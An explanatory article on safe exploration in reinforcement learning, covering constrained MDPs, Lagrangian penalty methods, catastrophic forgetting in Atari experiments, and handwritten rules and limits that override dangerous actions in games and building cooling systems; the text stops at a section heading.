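# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: using handwritten rules and human feedback to prevent harm early in training

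## How reinforcement learning works and what counts as unsafe exploration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its later scores. Engineers use it when good behaviour is easier to grade than to program. An agent without outside help finds out what an action does only by trying it, and some of the actions it tries do damage. Researchers in safe exploration look for ways to prevent that damage, or at least limit it, from the first action onwards while still letting the agent learn.

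### The learning loop

A delivery robot that carries parcels across a university campus, for example, repeats the same loop once a second. It reads its state, which consists of its position, speed, battery level, and distance to nearby people and kerbs. It then picks one of five actions, which are to accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or wait. The environment, meaning everything outside the controlling program, then produces a new state and a reward, say 10 points for a delivered parcel and minus 0.01 for every second on the road. One trip, from loading to delivery or to a time limit, is an episode.

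The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action, and training repeatedly adjusts this policy. A value function, V(s), gives the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its current policy. The value is high one metre from the recipient's door and low at the bottom of a ditch.

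The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, write it as the tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and r is the reward function. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action; "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, ten points three steps away count as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

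Most learning algorithms work with the action value Q(s, a), which is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , given s₀ = s and a₀ = a ]

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. If Q is 6 for turning left at a junction and 4 for turning right, the robot should turn left. But the agent has only estimates of Q, which are arbitrary at the start. After each step, it moves its old estimate slightly towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Until it tries an action, it has no reward with which to correct its estimate for that action.

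### Exploration, with and without a model

The agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A robot that always took the best-looking action might never find the shortcut behind the library. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration: with probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated Q, and with probability ε it picks one uniformly at random. If ε is 0.1, a robot that makes 3,600 decisions in an hour makes about 360 of them at random. If it has five actions to choose from, it will randomly pick "accelerate" about 72 times, whether or not someone is standing in front of it.

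García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, points out that some more elaborate methods treat every untried action as promising, and that others follow one exploratory plan for a long time, which could do more harm than random actions. A robot's random swerve may cancel out a second later, but if the robot spends a full minute trying to explore the area beyond a loading ramp, it will reach that area.

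An agent that has a model of the environment, meaning a way to predict the next state and reward, can test an action in simulation before taking it. A model-based agent learns this model or receives it from its designers, while a model-free agent adjusts its policy or Q estimates directly from what happened. If the robot's model includes its braking distance, the robot can reject an acceleration without having hit anything. But a model learned from experience is only as good as that experience. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue that safe exploration is almost impossible in a completely unknown environment, because only trial and error can reveal which steps are unsafe. Their method starts from prior knowledge in the form of an "uncertain model", which lists a set of possible next states for each state and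 action. The agent may take an action only if it could stay safe after reaching any state in the set.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

The usual way to write a safety requirement into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c(s, a), separate from the reward, and a budget d that people choose. For the robot, c might be 1 whenever it touches something and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of policy π over an episode and C(π) for its expected total cost. The task is then:

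maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate safety cost below a threshold, as the field's standard framework. One of their reasons is that the alternative, subtracting a penalty from the reward, requires the designer to guess the right size of penalty. Another is that safety requirements tend to saturate. Once a robot stays clear of everything, there is nothing further to gain, and a threshold reflects this better than a sliding trade-off. They also address an objection from alignment research that somebody still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong, so the problem has only moved. They reply that people can teach a cost function by example, just as they can a reward, and that "do not strike a person" carries over from task to task,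 unlike a reward for assembling widgets. That seems right as far as it goes, though the constraint is still only as good as its cost function.

Training produces a series of policies, π₁ to π_N, each of which controls the robot for a while. A safe final policy requires only that C(π_N) ≤ d, while safety during training requires C(π_n) ≤ d for every n from 1 to N. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states the training-time condition in this form and calls it the crux of safe exploration: while a robot learns, people can tolerate slow deliveries but not danger. The broader term "safe reinforcement learning" can mean safety during training, safety of the final policy, or both, since García and Fernández define it as covering safety during learning "and/or" deployment.

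In the technical literature, it is easy to confuse a safe final policy with safe learning. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that their algorithm returns a near-optimal policy with zero constraint violation, with probability as close to one as desired. This guarantee covers only the final policy. During learning, the algorithm uses deliberately low estimates of cost to encourage exploration, and the theory limits violations without ruling them out. The number of learning episodes needed grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is how far below the budget the safest possible policy stays, so halving ζ quadruples the episodes.

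Experiments show a similar gap. Ray and colleagues trained simulated robots on 18 tasks with obstacles and fragile objects. They compared a standard algorithm that ignored cost with a version that kept adjusting a penalty to meet a cost budget. After training, the second version overshot the budget by only 2.6% as much as the first. However, its average cost per step throughout training was 24.5% of the reference level set by the first. Part of that cost was within the budget, so the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, but a nearly compliant final policy is poor evidence that training was safe. Unsafe behavior in a simulator hurts nobody, so safety during training becomes pressing when the simulator is too crude, or does not exist, and the agent has to learn in the real world.

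### A limit on the average, or a ban

C(π) is an expected value, an average over many episodes. An average suits some costs. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what its battery holds, and the same applies to the delivery robot. An average doesn't suit collisions with people, because if each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a policy that hits someone on every tenth trip meets the constraint.

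A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference between limiting damage in every episode and limiting average damage. Each time the agent goes left, it earns one point and does one unit of damage. Once it goes right, it earns no more points and does no more damage. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy is to go left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly five units of damage. If damage must average at most c units, the best policy is to go left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6. Average damage is then also five units, but this works out to more than five units in about a third of episodes and fifteen or more in about one in fifteen.

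*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven constraint formulations, from a limit on expected total cost to a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. To relate these two, it uses the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per trip therefore keeps the risk of entering an unsafe state at or below 1% per trip, but over 1,000 training trips it still allows ten unsafe steps on average. Only a limit of zero rules out unsafe steps entirely, because the number of unsafe steps is never negative and so can average zero only if there are none.

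An action is catastrophic if the people in charge find it unacceptable at any time, even at the start of training. Such actions should be banned. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers problems of this strict type, where the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications.

### Adding up the harm

When some harm does occur, the obvious measure is the total cost, which is the sum of c over every step of every training episode. Early episodes count in full because anything the robot breaks on its third trip stays broken, even if it drives well by its thousandth. For catastrophic actions, the total is the number of times they occurred.

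Researchers use several variants, which can rank the same training runs differently. Liu and colleagues add up how far each episode's expected cost lies above or below the budget, so episodes under budget offset those over it. With a budget of 1, an episode with expected cost 0 followed by one with expected cost 2 gives a violation of zero. A stricter measure, which they cite from earlier work, counts only the excesses and gives 1. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, total cost divided by the number of steps, because it allows comparison between runs of unequal length, but they acknowledge that averaging over a long run can obscure a bad start. That is a serious drawback for a study of early harm, and the plain total is a safer measure. However, the total doesn't show whether unsafe steps were consecutive. Eckel and colleagues show two simulated paths with similar total cost, one with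 eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with never more than three, and argue that the long violation is more harmful. They propose also reporting the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps.

### Early work, and where people's knowledge can enter

The problem is older than the current wave of deep learning. Ray and colleagues trace it through papers from 2008 onwards, including a 2012 proposal by Moldovan and Abbeel to count an agent as safe if it can undo every mistake. Pecka and Svoboda's 2014 review of the available techniques noted that this proposal also rules out good irreversible actions, such as handing over a parcel. In 2015, a survey by García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the subject into the debate on AI accidents, called it arguably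 the most studied problem on its list, and asked for a varied set of test environments with hidden pitfalls. The AI company OpenAI released one such set, *Safety Gym*, in 2019, and the 18 tasks above come from it.

García and Fernández divide the methods that change exploration and put those that use outside knowledge in a separate category. This knowledge can come from sources such as initial information about the task, demonstrations, or a teacher's advice during learning. People can add it at four places in the robot's loop.

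| Place in the loop | Example for the delivery robot | What happens to a dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Recorded trips by a human driver; a cautious policy from a simulator | The agent proposes it less often |
| Between the proposed action and the environment | A rule, a computation or a watching person replaces "accelerate" with "brake" | It never reaches the environment |
| In the reward | Minus 50 points after a collision | It happens, and the agent learns to avoid it |
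| In judgements of behaviour | Staff compare two recorded trips and mark the better one | The agent learns that people disapprove of it |

Only an override, the replacement in the second row, acts on an individual action before it does harm. The other three change how likely the agent is to propose that action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and similar systems, concludes that training under constraints reduces unsafe proposals, but that protection is still needed when the agent acts because a constrained policy may propose something unsafe.

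## Why an agent with little experience causes harm

Any override needs knowledge from outside the agent, because an agent that starts from nothing can't tell a harmful action from a harmless one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. A network that has learned not to drive into cyclists may also avoid pedestrians if its sensor readings for the two are similar, but it would have learned this only after hitting a cyclist.

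### The arithmetic of trial and error

An agent on a ten-step path beside a cliff might have four actions at each step, three that carry it forward and one that takes it over the edge. An untrained agent that picks uniformly at random survives each step with probability 0.75, and the whole path with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. It reaches the tenth step on only 7.5% of its walks, so it learns least about the far end of the path. If it keeps a separate estimate for every position, it must fall at least ten times to discover all ten fatal actions.

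The agent keeps falling after it has learned the path, as long as it explores. Suppose its estimates now correctly mark every fatal action, but it still acts at random 10% of the time. At each step, the chance that it randomly picks the fatal action is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so it falls in 1 − 0.975¹⁰ of its episodes, or about 22%. Cutting random actions to 1% lowers this to about 2.5%, but the agent then explores only a tenth as much.

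The cliff is an easy hazard to learn about, because the fatal action is fatal every time. Suppose instead that cutting across a certain junction causes a collision once in 100 tries. The probability of n tries without a collision is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the agent needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If each crossing of a shortcut carries a 1% risk of collision, an agent needs 299 crossings to have a 95% chance of experiencing at least one collision. After 100 crossings, there is still a 37% chance that it has had none, in which case its experience makes the shortcut look better than it is. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tries, the agent needs about 30,000 tries. Gathering this experience also causes harm, since 299 crossings result in three collisions on average.

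### Why a penalty does not solve the problem

Penalizing the agent with a negative reward after each harmful action cannot prevent the first harm, because the agent learns about the penalty only by incurring it. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the value of accelerating towards a pedestrian at 6 and the value of braking at 4. A collision ends the trip with a reward of minus 50, and each update moves the old estimate 1% of the way towards the new result. The first collision lowers the estimate for accelerating from 6 to 5.44. Braking has the higher estimate only after the fourth collision, which lowers the estimate for accelerating to 3.79. A penalty of minus 1,000 would reduce the number of collisions needed from four to one.

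Saunders and colleagues used Atari video games to test whether a huge penalty would confine the harm to a few early accidents. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, they counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game. A person blocked all such moves in the first phase of training. After that, the agent was only penalized for them. The penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points, so no later gain could make up for it.

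The penalised agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, which caused more than ten thousand. But the penalised agent's catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. The same happened in the other two games, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Space Invaders is a weaker test, though, because its learning algorithm cut every reward to plus or minus 1, which kept the penalty small.

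To find out why, the researchers tested an agent while a trained classifier still blocked its catastrophic actions, so they could count its attempts without letting any succeed. They varied whether the network kept learning and whether the agent drew its actions at random from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode in Pong, with standard errors in brackets.

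| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The agent kept returning to the dangerous action because learning continued to update its network, and random choice was not the main cause. With learning on, switching from random to deterministic choice raised the attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13. Switching off learning reduced the attempts under both kinds of choice, and eliminated them under deterministic choice. The policy's probabilities also support this explanation, since the probability of a catastrophic action still swung between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 after the agent had mastered Pong.

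Saunders and colleagues attribute the repeated mistakes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once the agent stays away from the bottom of the screen, its new experience no longer includes the penalty for going there. Because the network uses the same weights for every state, updates for ordinary play also change its output near the bottom. In time the dangerous action becomes likely again, and the agent tries it, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, named this cycle after Sisyphus, whose boulder always rolled back down the hill. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders describes a self-driving car that learns not to run people over, forgets, and has to run over a few more to remember,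 repeating the cycle for as long as training lasts.

The table covers one learning algorithm in one simple game. Forgetting is also partly treatable. Lipton and colleagues train a second network, the "fear model", to predict whether a catastrophe is imminent, and use its prediction as an extra penalty. Their agents solved toy environments that ordinary agents could not. But a fear model needs examples of catastrophes, so unless people supply them from elsewhere, the agent must cause some before the model can help prevent more. Freezing the agent's network ended the attempts in Pong only when the agent also always took its most probable action, and a frozen agent no longer learns.

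### A price on constraint violations

Lagrangian methods, or primal-dual methods, adjust the size of the penalty during training, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. They take the constrained problem, maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, and fold it into one expression:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The number λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a "learned price of constraint violation". At λ = 2, every unit of cost takes two points off the agent's score. If the price is too low, the agent breaks the constraint, and if it is too high, the agent becomes so cautious that it earns little, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm alternates between two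 steps. It adjusts the policy (the "primal" part) to raise L at the current price, and then it adjusts the price (the "dual" part) according to the measured cost:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

Here α sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the untrained policy has a cost of 100, the multiplier starts at zero, and α is 0.01. Each update then adds 0.75 to the multiplier. If the policy becomes safe only when the multiplier reaches 3, and its cost stays near 100 until then, the algorithm needs four updates. With 50 episodes per update, the agent runs 200 episodes at about four times the cost limit.

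Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that Lagrangian methods are proven to eventually reach a good, compliant policy only if the penalty weight for breaking the constraint changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

Unsafe behavior can return after the safety cost first falls to its limit. The penalty weight rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the policy becomes compliant. The high weight makes the policy overly cautious, and the weight starts to fall. *SGPC* (2026), a proposal for steadier training, describes how reward then dominates again and can push the policy back out of the safe set. The weight is at its lowest when the cost crosses the limit again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations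 or overshoot in most of the *Safety Gym* tasks they tried.

A remedy from control engineering adds two terms to the basic update, which responds only to the accumulated excess cost. One term responds to the current excess and the other to how fast the cost is rising, so the penalty weight can increase before the agent reaches the limit. On tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the first term damped the oscillations and the second removed the overshoot. Raising α alone also damps the oscillations, but then the penalty weight jumps between extremes and the agent learns its task poorly.

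Even improved methods spend much of training over budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often the constraint was broken during training on two simulated driving tasks. With a standard learning algorithm, the violation rates were:

| Price update | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 68% | 81% |
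| Stooke and colleagues' update | 62% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues' update | 42% | 47% |

The new update works partly by setting a temporary limit at the agent's current cost and gradually lowering it to d. This avoids sudden jumps in the penalty weight, but it lets the agent exceed d at the start of training, when a robot learning on a real street would most need protection.

The policy can still exceed its cost limit when training ends. Spoor and colleagues ran 2,480 training runs and found no update rule that consistently performed best. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the rule with the extra term for the current excess over the limit ended training at an average cost of about 27. The basic rule ended at about 9 but earned less than a third as much reward.

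Mathematical guarantees for these methods often hide the oscillation. Most limit only the total violation after episodes under budget have offset those over it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains that such guarantees make only the final mixture safe, which is a policy drawn at random from all those used in training. The paper presents the first primal-dual algorithm with a proven limit that allows no offsetting. According to a follow-up, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024), that limit on total violation grows roughly as T⁰·⁹³, where T is the number of episodes. Training a thousand times longer therefore lowers the guaranteed limit on average violation per episode by only about 38%.

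Guaranteeing that an agent never violates a safety constraint requires prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) gives a method that, with high probability, causes no violations if the agent starts with a strictly safe policy and knows how far below the safety limit that policy stays. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the aim is only to keep the total violation bounded.

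### When mistakes cannot be undone

In all the examples so far, the agent can continue after an accident. Much of reinforcement learning theory guarantees this by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The cliff path is ergodic only if someone puts the agent back at the start after each fall. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the assumption of ergodicity and work out what happens to an agent that explores enough to become optimal.

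Their theorem concerns agents that are "asymptotically optimal". In any computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position, with probability 1. This is a modest standard, because an agent stuck at the bottom of a ravine meets it by doing as well as is possible there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that no course of action in the true environment keeps rewards close to the maximum forever.

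Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without also losing most of its other abilities.

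The proof shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose that, in some situation that keeps recurring, it tries a certain action five times and never again. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth try, and after that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second, it keeps passing up permanent maximum reward, so it isn't optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable environment. The No Heaven assumption rules out the case where the agent is already close to the maximum reward and would have little to gain from the sixth try.

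The same argument applies to sequences of actions, so the agent tries every possible sequence infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. If each dangerous attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ. As in the junction calculation, this is below 5% after 299 attempts and keeps shrinking towards zero. A second theorem gives a slightly weaker result for agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time.

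The theorem implies that nobody can build an agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment and also sure to stay intact and capable in a dangerous one. It can't be used to estimate the risk in a month of training, because destruction could come in the first week or after a billion years. It also doesn't cover most agents in practical use. Cohen and colleagues note that epsilon-greedy exploration can miss rare events and so is not asymptotically optimal in general environments. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the falls from the cliff or the catastrophes in Pong.

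A Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with a probability for each possible environment and maximises its expected reward, may decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the change never happens. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the expected value of another try is below 0.46, so the agent chooses the action that gives 0.5.

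Whether an agent with little experience stops exploring in time depends on the probabilities it started with. In an online discussion of the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen says that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some choice of starting probabilities. He advises, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it," and would leave exploring to a person or another trusted party.

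One participant objected that the theorem concerns an agent that must prepare for worlds in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, which a sensible agent could ignore. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that an agent with a good model can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen, much as people try new foods without expecting to be poisoned. This seems right, but the agent first has to get a good model without destroying itself.

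Later work makes the extra assumptions explicit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reduces the dilemma to a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a simpler setting with no mentor, where some harm is irreparable. It proves two impossibility results about the need for caution and its limits, then gives a cautious algorithm. The algorithm's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero if the situations it meets come from a fixed distribution. However, it relies on being able to abstain when the risk looks too high, which may not be an option for a delivery robot halfway across a busy road.

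## Handwritten rules that replace a dangerous action

An agent can avoid a dangerous action it has never tried if someone has written a rule describing what makes that action dangerous. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) added such rules to epsilon-greedy exploration and tested them in five simple games. The rules refer only to the current situation, such as where the nearest car is, so the agent doesn't need a model of the environment.

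### How a rule overrides an action

In Crossroad, the simplest of the games, the agent has to cross a road on which seven cars drive left or right. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and a collision ends the game. To check an action, the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the objects within a small region around the agent.
2. It turns each object's position into a distance, such as "close", and a direction, such as "north". A car just above the agent becomes close(agent, car) and north(agent, car).
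3. It combines these facts with the proposed action and looks for a matching rule. One rule is: if close(agent, object) and north(agent, object), then not "up".
4. If a rule forbids the action, the program picks a replacement at random from the actions that no rule forbids.

When a single car is just above the agent, the rules forbid "up" and replace it with one of the other four actions at random, each with a 25% chance. The random choice ignores everything the agent has learned, so the agent may move down even if it estimates that standing still is better.

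Nikonova and colleagues tested two versions. "Guided exploration" checks only the random actions of the epsilon-greedy method, while "full guidance" also checks the actions the agent picks because they have the highest estimated value. If 10% of the delivery robot's decisions are random, guided exploration leaves the other 90% unchecked. These decisions are risky partly because guided exploration keeps the agent from trying forbidden actions at random, so it has little experience with which to correct its estimates of their value. If a forbidden action happens to have the highest estimate, the agent takes it.

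Neither version protects the agent when the rules forbid every action, for example when cars approach from several sides and even standing still would cause a collision. The program then picks at random from all the actions, including the worst one.

### Results in the five games

The other four games came from the Atari console. In Freeway the agent crosses a road as often as it can before time runs out, in Frostbite it jumps between floating platforms, in Ms. Pac-Man it avoids ghosts, and in Space Invaders it dodges bullets. All agents used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network. They had the same network and settings and differed only in how they chose actions. The table shows the highest reward each agent reached in 25,000 training episodes.

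| Agent | Crossroad | Freeway | Frostbite | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without rules | −0.8 | 27.3 | 358 | 2,780 | 1,155 |
| Guided exploration | 1.0 | 28.9 | 490 | 3,558 | 1,470 |
| Full guidance | 1.0 | 30.5 | 470 | 3,820 | 1,670 |
| Human player | 1.0 | 29.6 | 4,335 | 6,952 | 1,669 |

In each game of Crossroad, an agent scores 1 for crossing and −1 for a collision, so the agent without rules, which averaged −0.8, crossed in at most one game out of ten. Both agents with rules learned to cross every time.

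These scores are a poor measure of harm during training. To measure that harm, Nikonova and colleagues plotted how often each agent died or collided, relative to the agent without rules. The rules reduced deaths in all five games but didn't eliminate them, and the reduction was much smaller in some games than in others. The gain in reward may not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers deliberately chose games in which an agent has to stay safe to score well. In a task where the fastest route to the goal is also the riskiest, a safety rule would reduce the reward an agent earns.

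They also compared the rules with a penalty in a modified Crossroad. Only one agent lost a point for each collision, and it had no rules. That agent did no better than the agents with rules, or even than a plain DQN that received no penalty. The test covered only one game and one penalty size, but the result fits the earlier argument that an agent has to collide before it can learn from a penalty.

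Writing rules by hand takes time, so Nikonova and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier to label states as safe or unsafe, then used it to check the state that each action would lead to. In Crossroad, an agent with this learned rule improved at almost the same rate as one with handwritten rules. Unlike the handwritten rules, the learned rule requires predicting the next state. Like Lipton and colleagues' fear model, it also needs examples of harm, which people must supply or the agent must cause.

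### Fixed limits in cooling plants

Engineers have used fixed limits to constrain learning controllers in real buildings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built to control cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and picks the best settings that satisfy limits written by the operators. The local control system then checks these settings against its own limits before applying them. If the system violates a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with ordinary rules as a backup. The engineers kept the system within a narrow operating range, which somewhat reduced energy savings. Savings still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

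Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a similar system in much more detail in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane, which provides building-management systems, to test it on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The agent controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air. Each action consisted of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. The engineers and building managers wrote 59 limits on these settings and 24 on later sensor readings.

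The program first generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits. Without the limits, even a coarse search would have had to cover about 10 million. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and future sensor readings for each combination. The program discarded a combination if the average prediction plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeded a limit. For example, if water must stay at or below 45°F, the program rejects a combination with an average prediction of 44.7°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F, because the total is 45.2°F. The program explored in 5% of its decisions, choosing only from the remaining combinations and favouring those that looked promising and whose energy use was uncertain.

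The program can guarantee the 59 limits on settings because it chooses the settings itself, but the 24 limits on sensor readings hold only if its predictions are right. The agent kept to the sensor limits most of the time, about as reliably as Trane's existing rule-based controller. In three-month trials that alternated between the two controllers each day, the agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

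Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted settings. Nikonova and colleagues' program would choose at random then, but the cooling system returned control to the existing controller. It also did this if a reading broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and Trane then had to switch the agent back on by hand.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence doesn't rule out predictive control, which plans with a model of the plant. But Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

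Some learning controllers for cooling rely on the reward instead of replacing dangerous actions. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) uses a reward that encourages the agent to respect hard limits in a plant serving nine buildings at an Australian university. Such a reward, like a penalty, doesn't stop the agent from trying actions that violate those limits. The paper reports power savings of up to 28% over a rule-based controller.

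### Masking, replacing and projecting

A program that identifies forbidden actions can prevent them in three ways. Masking removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose, then swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one, which can be random or a fixed response such as braking. Projection swaps a forbidden action for the nearest permitted one.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.4, each of the two turns 0.2, and braking and waiting 0.1 each. If a rule forbids accelerating, masking divides the other probabilities by 0.6 so they add up to 1 again. Random replacement instead splits the 0.4 equally among the four permitted actions.

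| Action | Original policy | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn left | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Masking doesn't change the relative probabilities of the permitted actions, so if the agent was twice as likely to turn as to brake, it still is. Random replacement makes those probabilities more equal, so the agent explores more among the permitted actions.

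Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous quantities such as a steering angle. It solves the problem

minimise distance(a, a′) subject to a′ being permitted

where a is the proposed action and a′ is the one that the robot carries out. Suppose the robot can steer between −20° and 20°, but obstacles on both sides leave only −5° to 5° permitted. If the agent proposes 16°, projection gives 5°. Random replacement gives any angle between −5° and 5°. A continuous form of masking shrinks the whole steering range to fit the permitted one, so that 16° becomes 4°.

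*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. The safety check calculated which states the system could stay safe in instead of using handwritten rules, but the three methods work the same way with either. All three prevented every safety violation during training, while the unprotected agents still caused violations after their learning had levelled off.

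On the drone task, random replacement earned the highest average reward and changed the agent's actions much less often than projection did. Projection often picks an action on the very edge of the permitted range, which can leave fewer permitted actions at the next step, and small rounding errors can make its optimisation problem unsolvable. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against it unless engineers already have a suitable controller. Masking works well when there is a short list of actions, but their continuous version requires the permitted range to have the same centre as the full one, so a robot with an obstacle on only one side would lose harmless steering angles on the other.

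Results from two low-dimensional tasks can't show which method is best in general, and the other experiments that Krasowski and colleagues review had mixed results. In car-following, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In energy management, a fixed safe response performed better than a random one.

### What the agent learns from an override

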